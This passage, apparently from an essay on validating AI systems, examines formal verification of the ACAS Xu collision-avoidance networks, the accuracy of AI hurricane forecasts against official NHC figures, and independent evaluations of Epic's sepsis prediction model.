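which is at most 2, because x is at most 2. This bound is tighter because it keeps track of the fact that both units depend on the same x. In a large network, the solver carries such lines from layer to layer and splits cases only where the bounds are still too loose.

### From 2017 to 2026

Each of the ten requirements applied to between one and 45 of the networks, which made 171 cases for Reluplex to check. It proved the requirement in 130 cases, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time on five. Proving the head-on requirement for all 42 networks it applied to took about eight hours, but one case involving a distant intruder took 50 hours.

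Thirty-five of the 36 refutations concerned the same requirement, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The networks violated it because they are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory. This bias turned out to be acceptable, so the requirement was wrong. The other refutation revealed an input for which a network's output did not match the table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

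Solvers have improved greatly since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs answered all 186 questions in an expanded version of the ACAS Xu test, with less than two minutes allowed for each question. They proved the property in 139 cases and refuted it in 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with case splitting, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, settled 3,108.

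A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition, which classifies photographs, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and the winner proved all 18 requirements for it. But the winner settled only 38 of 60 questions about networks that classify much smaller pictures. The organizers had deliberately included hard questions in that set.

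Most of the image requirements are that the network's label stay the same when a particular picture is changed slightly. Among the requirements closer to engineering, one set covers whether a network's plan for a power grid stays within physical limits, and another covers whether an estimate of an aircraft part's remaining life falls in an expected range.

The solvers themselves contain mistakes. The organizers penalized the winner once, and another program 94 times, for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. To catch such mistakes, the competition includes networks built from logical formulas with known answers, much as engineers test simulation codes on problems with known solutions. The organizers want solvers to eventually produce proofs that other programs can check.

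### Rounding

A proof normally describes a network that calculates with exact real numbers, whereas an aircraft's computer rounds after every step. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1, but a computer working in single precision gets 0 if it adds first and 1 if it subtracts first.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point errors to find inputs that violated requirements a solver had reported as proved. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behavior changes with the precision or order of the arithmetic, and every solver they tested gave wrong results on them. Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that its results were not fully guaranteed.

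These attacks were deliberate. Ordinary rounding is a smaller concern for ACAS Xu because it should matter mainly when two scores are nearly equal, and engineers can allow for it by requiring a minimum gap between them.

### Does the requirement capture safety?

A more basic problem is that a network can meet a requirement and still be unsafe. The head-on requirement rules out "clear of conflict" but allows any turn, even one in the wrong direction. It also applies very late. Two aircraft approaching each other at 980 and 960 feet per second cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, during which even a strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. Proving the requirement shows that the network behaves sensibly in this situation, but the turn would hardly help two aircraft at the same altitude.

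The proof also covers only a single run of the network, while ACAS Xu combines several. Because its sensors are imperfect, the system considers several possible positions for the intruder, calculates the scores for each and chooses the action with the lowest weighted average. Suppose there are two equally likely positions and, for simplicity, only one turn in each direction. The scores for clear, left and right are 5, 4 and 9 in the first position and 5, 9 and 4 in the second. "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score in either position, so both runs meet the requirement. But the averages are 5, 6.5 and 6.5, so the system reports "clear of conflict".

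Engineers could also write a requirement for the average, but they would still have to decide what to require over a whole encounter, in which each advisory changes where the aircraft will be when the system gives the next one.

### Flying the advice

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters. This is called a closed-loop analysis because the network's output affects its later inputs. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. They made assumptions that favored the system, namely that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory immediately, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

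They worked backward from every possible collision, one second at a time, to see whether the aircraft could have started outside the system's range of about 11 miles. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. When they found a path to a collision, they replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

They usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, when the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both numbers describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

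Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the version with rounded inputs, and only at restricted speeds. One proof, for aircraft speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Another took about a minute but fixed the speeds at 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder. For the original networks, they found a case in which the aircraft, flying at 964 feet per second, collided with the intruder. The analysis doesn't show whether the networks introduced these faults or learned them from the table.

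Random testing would have missed many of them. In 1.5 million simulated encounters at the same altitude, Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions, and none at the more extreme speeds where their own method had found them. They also criticize the usual measure of success, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system, because a system can reduce the total while causing some that would not otherwise have happened.

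The ACAS Xu case is evidence that even the strictest form of verification is not enough on its own. Coveney and Highfield would agree, since they also require validation and a stated uncertainty, which a proof about a network's output does not provide.

### "This scan shows cancer"

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because a few numbers describe an encounter and each has a clear meaning. A condition such as "directly ahead" can be written as a range of angles. A medical scan may contain millions of pixels, and nobody knows which inequalities on their brightness separate scans that show cancer from scans that don't, which is why a network is trained for the task.

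Researchers can prove a weaker requirement, that the label stays the same for every picture x′ close to a given picture x:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

In several of the competition's tests, ε is between 1/255 and 8/255 of the brightness range. One network in these tests labeled 84 percent of pictures correctly. For 66 percent of all the pictures, a solver could prove that the network would keep the correct label under any change of up to 2/255. Unless a person has labeled the original picture, this kind of proof shows only that the network is consistent. If the network has missed a tumor, the proof guarantees that it will also miss it in nearly identical scans. A scan of another patient is far outside the range that the proof covers.

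Another option is to use a second network to define the requirement. One of the competition's networks generates pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The requirement is that the estimate roughly match the chosen distance. The proof then shows that the two networks agree, but both could be wrong.

### Aviation standards

Aircraft certification relies on tracing software back to written requirements. Machine learning doesn't fit this approach well because developers infer the functions from data instead of coding them from requirements (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*).

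The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Its first report, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), concluded that existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*. A second document, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), classifies AI techniques but sets no objectives for developers to meet.

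The committee's main project is a standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. In a presentation that month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026, but the working group's EUROCAE page lists 31 December 2026.

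## AI weather and hurricane forecasts

Forecasters can check an AI weather model by comparing each prediction with the actual weather a few days later. They call this verification, but engineers would call it validation. Nobody has written requirements that a solver could prove these models meet, as computer scientists did for ACAS Xu. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC), which issues the official hurricane forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, began using AI models in its operations in June 2025.

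### Learning from past weather

A conventional weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and solves the equations for its motion and heat on a supercomputer. An AI model starts from the same kind of estimate but uses a neural network to predict what comes next. Most of these networks learn from reanalyses, according to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. A reanalysis reconstructs past weather on a uniform global grid by combining decades of observations with a physics-based model.

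In a typical training example, the network receives the weather at noon on some past day and learns to predict the weather at 6 p.m. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input, so a 15-day forecast needs 60 steps.

The model that the NHC has used most comes from Google DeepMind. At each six-hour step, it predicts temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels of the atmosphere, along with details of any cyclone, such as wind speed and central pressure (Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext Cyclones* lists all the variables). Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), a summary of a paper published in Nature that August, reports that the model was trained on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. On cyclones from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were on average about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

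The model's grid cells are 28 kilometers across, which is very coarse for predicting a hurricane's strongest winds. DeepMind says it doesn't fully understand how the model does so well at this resolution.

### Many forecasts instead of one

Small errors in the starting conditions can grow until a forecast is useless. Forecasters therefore run an ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different setups, and judge the uncertainty from how much the results differ. For Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the forecasts in the European physics-based ensemble separated into several clusters a few days ahead, which a single average position would have hidden.

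DeepMind's ensemble combines four separately trained networks, much like the deep ensembles tried on reactor data. It also adds random perturbations inside each network, which learns during training how they should affect the forecast. One 15-day forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, and DeepMind raised the number of members from 50 in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026. If a network gives an outcome a 1 percent chance, a 50-member ensemble will miss it about 60 percent of the time, but it should appear in about ten of 1,000 members. Adding members cannot produce an outcome to which the network gives zero probability.

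The usual loss, mean squared error, would be a poor way to train such a model. Suppose a storm is equally likely to strike either of two towns, with 100-knot winds in the one it hits and 20-knot winds in the other. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 60 knots in both towns, which is too weak for one town, too strong for the other and certain to be wrong. DeepMind instead trains its networks on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades the whole ensemble against what happened:

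CRPS = (1/M) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the xᵢ are the predictions of the M members and y is the observed value. The first term is the members' average error. The second gives credit for spread, as half the average difference between two members picked at random. A lower score is better, and for a single forecast the score is simply the size of the error.

Suppose four ensemble members predict winds of 90, 100, 110 and 120 knots, and the storm reaches 115. Their errors are 25, 15, 5 and 5, which average 12.5. The average difference between two members, counting each member paired with itself, is also 12.5. The score is the average error minus half the average difference, or 12.5 − 6.25 = 6.25, and lower is better. A second ensemble predicts 103, 104, 106 and 107 knots. It has the same mean, 105, but a worse score, 10 − 0.875, or about 9.1, because its predictions are less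 spread out and their mean is no closer to 115. If the storm had reached exactly 105 knots, the second ensemble would have scored better, with about 0.6 against 3.75 for the first.

Forecasters also check whether an ensemble's spread matches its errors. The two ensembles have standard deviations of 12.9 and 1.8 knots, and both means were off by 10 knots. One storm is too little evidence to judge either ensemble, but if the second were usually off by 10 knots, users who relied on its spread would be badly overconfident. Over many forecasts, the root-mean-square error of the mean should equal the typical spread multiplied by √(1 + 1/M), where M is the number of ensemble members. This factor is close to 1 for a large ensemble.

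Another check is to rank each observation among the ensemble members. With 49 members there are 50 possible ranks, and each should come up about 2 percent of the time. If the observation falls outside the ensemble's range much more than 4 percent of the time, the ensemble is too narrow or biased.

### Against the official forecasts

The NHC publishes the errors of its own forecasts and of the models its forecasters consult. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares these errors for the 2025 season. It uses the average of DeepMind's ensemble and includes only times when every listed model was available. The table gives the average errors, with the NHC's official forecast first and DeepMind's second.

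| NHC / DeepMind, 2025 | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track (nautical miles) | 31.1 / 26.4 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 168.5 / 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | 27.3 / 27.5 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 111.9 / 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind speed (knots) | 9.3 / 9.4 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 |
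| Eastern Pacific wind speed (knots) | 7.9 / 8.6 | 10.3 / 11.5 | 10.5 / 12.9 | 14.5 / 15.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

Cangialosi and his co-authors write that DeepMind's model "slightly" outperformed the National Hurricane Center's official Atlantic track forecasts at the shorter lead times, although the model's errors were 15 to 18 percent smaller from one to three days ahead. The two were about equally accurate on wind speed in the Atlantic, and the center's forecasts were better in the Pacific.

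Some seasons are harder to forecast than others, so the NHC also converts errors into skill, the percentage improvement over a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent motion and the behavior of past storms. The baseline's three-day error in the Atlantic was 293.5 nautical miles, so DeepMind's skill was 100 × (293.5 − 66.5)/293.5, or 77 percent, compared with 72 percent for the official forecast.

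The comparison rests on fewer independent cases than it appears to. The three-day Atlantic figures come from 103 forecasts and the five-day figures from 59, but the NHC forecasts each storm every six hours, and successive forecasts tend to share the same mistakes. The human forecasters could also consult the AI model during the season, so the official forecasts partly reflect its output. Several of the people who evaluate the forecasts, including Cangialosi and Martinez, co-wrote DeepMind's Nature paper. However, the calculation is simple and the NHC publishes its forecasts as it makes them, which makes the results easier to check.

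According to the National Weather Service interview with Hogsett, another co-author, the official forecast outperforms any individual model. The NHC's own figures for 2025 track forecasts mostly contradict this.

DeepMind's model continued to lead on track forecasts in 2026. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that through 6 September the model's five-day track errors were up to 30 percent smaller than the NHC's. The model roughly matched the official forecast on wind speed, but a blend of models called HCCA did better than either. When Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October, conventional models had first pointed toward Louisiana, while DeepMind's forecasts favored the Florida Panhandle from the start. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the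 NHC's blended forecast was still better on the storm's strength.

### How forecasters use it

In 2026 the NHC added the DeepMind model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Specialists then decide how to weigh the aids and individual models, using aircraft and satellite data on the storm's current structure, before the NHC issues a forecast.

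Forecasters also smooth out sudden changes between updates. Before Hurricane Lowell brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's predicted track swung back and forth between updates, while the official forecast moved steadily east. DeepMind had the lower average error, but James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the 2026 figures, judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner. Average error doesn't measure these swings, which matter because an emergency manager can't evacuate a county every time the forecast shifts toward it.

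Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, is the best-known case in which DeepMind's model influenced a warning. DeepMind says that the model's predictions of rapid strengthening helped the NHC warn people early. Slides from NOAA, the agency that includes the NHC, show that the official track forecast four days before landfall was off by only 11 nautical miles. DeepMind's track forecasts for the storm were as good or slightly better. The forecasters also had other evidence, so the case shows that they relied on the model but not what they would have predicted without it.

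The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both a physics-based model and an AI system, AIFS. Lowry writes that AIFS's track forecasts in 2025 were about as good as DeepMind's and better than the physics-based model's, but that its intensity forecasts were worse than simple climatology. Validating AIFS on track alone would have missed this weakness. The physics-based model's intensity forecasts also had little or no skill in the Atlantic and none in the eastern Pacific, according to the NHC's 2025 tables, so including physical equations does not by itself guarantee a useful prediction.

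ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* traces much of the AIFS problem to its training. Training the network over several forecast steps in a row made its tracks more accurate but its storms much too weak. A version trained without that stage kept most of the track improvement and predicted intensity better than the physics-based model beyond 36 hours.

ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* describes another remedy, a second network that learns and corrects the errors AIFS tends to make. According to Lowry, ECMWF introduced the correction in August 2026, and in tests on 2025 storms it cut the intensity error by a factor of three. It applied only to the single forecast, so forecasters still had to allow for winds that were too weak in the ensemble. Developers thus found two ways to reduce a specific fault identified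 by validation, without interpreting the network's weights, although Coveney and Highfield say that the checks cannot guide improvements to a network.

### Storms missing from the training data

Good results on ordinary hurricanes do not show how well a network will forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. Researchers call such events gray swans, which *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) defines as plausible but unobserved extremes. Coveney and Highfield write that AI cannot forecast them.

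In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether an AI weather model can forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, published in PNAS. They removed all cyclones of Category 3 or above from the reanalysis data, trained versions of FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on the rest, and used them to forecast real Category 5 storms. The network forecast everyday global weather about as well as a version trained with the strong storms included, but it failed to predict how strong the Category 5 storms would become, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weaker storms. When the researchers removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network retained some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

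Global accuracy scores barely changed when the network lost its ability to predict the most dangerous storms, so a good global score does not show that a model can predict them. DeepMind's good forecast of Melissa also does not show that its model can extrapolate, because the training data included many powerful hurricanes.

Newer models do better on cyclones in general. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested three AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. One of them, FGN, uses the same design as DeepMind's hurricane model. In 2025, FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could compare. Its advantage in continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) was larger near cyclones than across the globe.

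But FGN's strongest winds were too weak, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference winds on average. The reanalysis that FGN first learned from also underestimates peak winds, and later training on sharper data did not fully remove the bias. DeepMind's hurricane model also learns from storm records, which may be why it did well on wind speed in the NHC's figures. The ranks of the observations among FGN's forecasts also showed errors in its spread. The test included only cyclones that formed, so it doesn't measure how often each model predicts storms that never appear.

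Chalumeau and colleagues trained their networks on data that included strong storms, so they did not repeat the missing-cyclone experiment. Their study weakens the general claim that AI fails on extreme weather, but it does not show whether a newer network could predict a hurricane stronger than any in its training data.

### Records

Record-breaking weather offers a more natural test, because the network's training data cannot contain a higher value for that place, but the results conflict. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that physics-based models were better at predicting record heat, cold and wind. In October, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reported the opposite for heat. AI ensembles missed far fewer records than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, and their probabilities for extreme heat were well calibrated.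 They also did much better than ECMWF's ensemble when checked against weather station measurements.

The two studies probably disagree partly because one compared single forecasts and the other compared ensembles. A network trained to minimize squared error tends to avoid extreme values because it predicts the average of the possible outcomes, which is also why it would predict 60 knots in both towns. In an ensemble, some members can predict a record even when the average is moderate.

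*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines how the choice of test cases affects the ranking of models. Suppose a city breaks its heat record on 10 days out of 1,000, and one model always predicts temperatures 2 degrees too high. If the models are tested only on those 10 days, this one may look best, because the test excludes the many days on which it raised a false alarm. Scoring forecast probabilities on all 1,000 days avoids rewarding this bias.

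The newer evidence on heat shows that AI can forecast some unprecedented heat waves. But a heat record often exceeds the old one by only a degree or so, and the training data may include higher temperatures from other places. Forecasting such a record therefore requires much less extrapolation than predicting Category 5 storms after training only on weak ones.

### The butterfly effect

Coveney and Highfield also argue that AI models cannot simulate the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances that limits how far ahead anyone can predict the weather. Tobias Selz and George Craig tested this in 2023 by making very small changes to the starting conditions of Pangu-Weather, an early AI model that produces single forecasts. The changes grew far too slowly, so someone who trusted the model would conclude that better measurements could extend forecasts almost without limit. When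 Selz and Craig used starting errors as large as those in real forecasts, the model behaved much more like a physics-based one.

This is a failure to capture the physics, but it may do little harm to a hurricane forecast. DeepMind's ensemble can work without tiny errors growing correctly, because it is trained on CRPS, a score that improves when the ensemble's spread fits past outcomes. The failure matters more when someone uses a model to estimate, for example, how much a new satellite would improve forecasts. Past accuracy would not show how large that improvement would be, and a network with a good record might still fail Selz and Craig's test.

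### Trust from repeated checking

Some forecasters are uneasy about relying on a model that nobody can explain. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that meteorologists like to know why a model gets the right answer. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN had learned at least one physical regularity, that stronger winds go with lower central pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in its forecasts, close to the −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses, although its training score never compared wind with pressure. They caution that reproducing the pattern doesn't show that the network has learned the mechanism behind it.

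The NHC already quantifies part of its forecast uncertainty from its track record alone. The cone on its maps shows where the center of a storm will probably go. Forecasters draw it from circles just large enough to contain two-thirds of the official forecast errors of the past five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the circles have a radius of 95 nautical miles at three days and 200 at five. This method works whether a forecast came from equations, a neural network or a person. But every storm in a basin gets the same circles, however unpredictable it is. An ensemble can give a different range for each storm, if its spread is reliable.

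The NHC has good reason to rely on DeepMind's model for track forecasts of ordinary storms, because the model has been validated on new storms for two seasons and its errors are known. Verification in the engineer's sense is largely missing, as it was for the reactor networks. Coveney and Highfield's claim that verification, validation and uncertainty quantification are all necessary therefore looks too strict here, unless ordinary software tests count as verification. Their case for the importance of physics is stronger, since physics-based models helped to produce both the reanalysis that the network learned from and the starting conditions for each forecast.

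Few other fields could build trust in the same way. The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, a quiet year by that measure, and learned the outcome of each within five days. Reanalyses provide decades of uniform data for testing a new model before anyone depends on it. A warning also doesn't change the storm's path, so forecasters can still measure the error after people have acted, whereas a doctor who treats a patient because of a prediction may prevent the outcome that would have tested it. Forecasters can also compare the networks with physics-based models. The National Weather Service values this comparison because the two types of model tend to make different errors, so a large disagreement is a reason for caution.

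AI models have the shortest track record on the strongest storms, which matter most. The Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, the second-highest total for any season, but three storms are too few to show much about how a model performs at the extremes. Updates make the problem worse because each new version starts with no record of live forecasts, although developers can test it on old storms that they kept out of its training data. Lowry told Meszaros that developers can improve AI models in months or even weeks, compared with a year or more for conventional ones. By September 2026, DeepMind was displaying forecasts from an experimental successor, WeatherNext 3.

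## The Epic sepsis alarm

Hospitals waited years for the kind of information about the Epic Sepsis Model's errors that hurricane forecasters get within days of each forecast. The model scans patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff. Epic Systems, whose electronic records software more than half of US hospitals use, released it in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by June 2021, when a University of Michigan team published what it described as the first independent validation.

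### Fifty inputs and a score

Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. It affects 1.7 million US adults a year, according to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute's summary *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Its common signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses, so doctors often recognize it late. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a 4 percent increase in mortality for each hour treatment is delayed.

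The original model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic fitted the weights to more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The 50 inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses, past visits and medication orders, Epic's Emily Barey told Siwicki in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*.

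The program recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital chose. Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, chose 6, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

Each weight in Epic's model belongs to a named input, so Coveney and Highfield's objection that the weights in a neural network have no meaning does not apply here. Epic also says that its customers can see the full formula. But even with the formula, a hospital had to compare the scores with what happened to patients to learn how often an alert would be right.

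### The Michigan test

The Michigan team, which included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, examined 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis using criteria similar to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and found it in 2,552 hospitalizations. They excluded stays in which the model could have alerted staff, so the alerts did not influence the care they studied.

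Out of every 1,000 hospitalizations, about 66 involved sepsis and 180 reached the alert threshold, but only 22 did both. The percentages below come from Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases that triggered an alert | 22 of 66, or 33% |
| Specificity | Share of stays without sepsis that triggered no alert | 776 of 934, or 83% |
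| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that were right | 22 of 180, or 12% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of stays with no alert that had no sepsis | 776 of 820, or 95% |

The 95 percent is less reassuring than it looks, because 93 percent of all the stays had no sepsis anyway.

Unlike these four figures, the area under the curve (AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 4 and 9, and three without it score 2, 5 and 7. The patient who scored 9 ranks above all three patients without sepsis, and the patient who scored 4 ranks above one. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUC of 0.67. The Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported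 0.76 to 0.83.

An alarm is most useful when it finds patients whom clinicians have missed. The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, but only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics. It raised about 6,900 alerts in total, so staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts for each of those 183 patients. MedCity News (2021) also quotes the view that the false alarms caused nurses "moral distress", because each one made them wonder whether they were failing the patient.

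### When the alarm is worth having

Whether 22 true alerts justify 158 false ones depends on what staff do in response. A quick check by a nurse costs little, while a course of strong antibiotics can harm a patient who doesn't need it. Analysts summarize this trade-off as a treatment threshold, the risk of sepsis at which a clinician would consider the response just worthwhile. A clinician with a threshold of 10 percent would accept nine unnecessary responses to reach one patient with sepsis, so each false alarm costs a ninth of what a true one is worth. For a threshold t, the cost is t/(1 − t), and

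net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false ones and N the number of hospitalizations.

The published figures agree to within rounding. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases, so it caught 843, or 33 percent. Eighteen percent of 38,455 is about 6,920 alerts. The 843 caught cases are 12 percent of those alerts, matching the reported predictive value. TP/N is 0.0219 and FP/N is 0.158.

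At a threshold of 10 percent, the net benefit is 0.0219 − 0.158/9, or about +0.004, which is equivalent to finding four extra cases per 1,000 hospitalizations with no false alarms. At 20 percent, a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a true one. The net benefit is then 0.0219 − 0.158/4, or about −0.018, so the hospital would do better to switch the alarm off.

The break-even threshold is 12 percent, which is the share of alerts that are correct. At thresholds below about 5 percent, the hospital would do better to respond to every patient, because even those without an alert have a 5 percent risk. The alarm is therefore worth having only at thresholds between about 5 and 12 percent.

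This calculation counts all 843 true alerts as benefits. If only the 183 patients without timely antibiotics count, the break-even point falls below 3 percent. This count is strict, since a second look may also help patients already on antibiotics, but it better reflects why hospitals buy an early warning system.

### Epic's reply and the meaning of "sepsis"

Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the analysis did not account for the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that Michigan's threshold was relatively low, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms for nurses and attending physicians. A higher threshold would do so, but it would also miss more than two-thirds of the cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

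Most of the dispute was over how to define the outcome. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh objects that billing practices vary between hospitals and that a model trained this way learns to predict only the sepsis that clinicians recognize, at the time they recognize it. He adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides were measuring different things.

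There is no agreed standard for deciding which patients have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, so the choice of definition can more than double the number of cases. The engineer who tested the metal bracket could include the thermometer's uncertainty in the comparison, but a hospital validating a sepsis model has no equivalent figure for the diagnoses it compares the model against.

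The time of onset is just as uncertain. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used research definition of sepsis. An alarm that sounds three hours before onset by that definition may therefore come four hours after a doctor would have recommended antibiotics.

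### Inputs that reflect a doctor's suspicion

Suppose a model's only input is whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. Doctors order the test when they suspect an infection, so the model would separate patients with sepsis from the rest fairly well in old records, but the doctor would learn nothing new from its predictions.

Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested whether Epic's model had this problem. They used 77,582 hospitalizations, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and varied when they stopped counting scores. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria.

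| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the model did slightly worse than chance. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024), lead researcher Jenna Wiens suggests that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. Antibiotics, for example, were one of the inputs.

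Part of the fall occurs because less information is available early in a stay. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model. The lack of early data may therefore account for more than half of the fall in Epic's model, and the inputs that reflect clinicians' behavior are a likely cause of the rest.

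Kamran and colleagues judged each stay by its highest score, which may also have lowered the result. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria after five hours, while those without it stayed for a median of 86 hours, so they had many more chances to reach a high score. But a live alarm has the same weakness, because it sounds whenever the score crosses the threshold.

For an early warning system, the quantity of interest is whether a patient has sepsis that nobody yet suspects. A model can predict sepsis accurately over a whole stay and still fail to predict this. Epic responded to the 2024 study by pointing to organizations that had used the model in other workflows and reported better patient outcomes, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

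### One model, many hospitals

The model's performance also depended on the hospital. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom reports on a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. These differences in patients between hospitals are a form of distribution shift.

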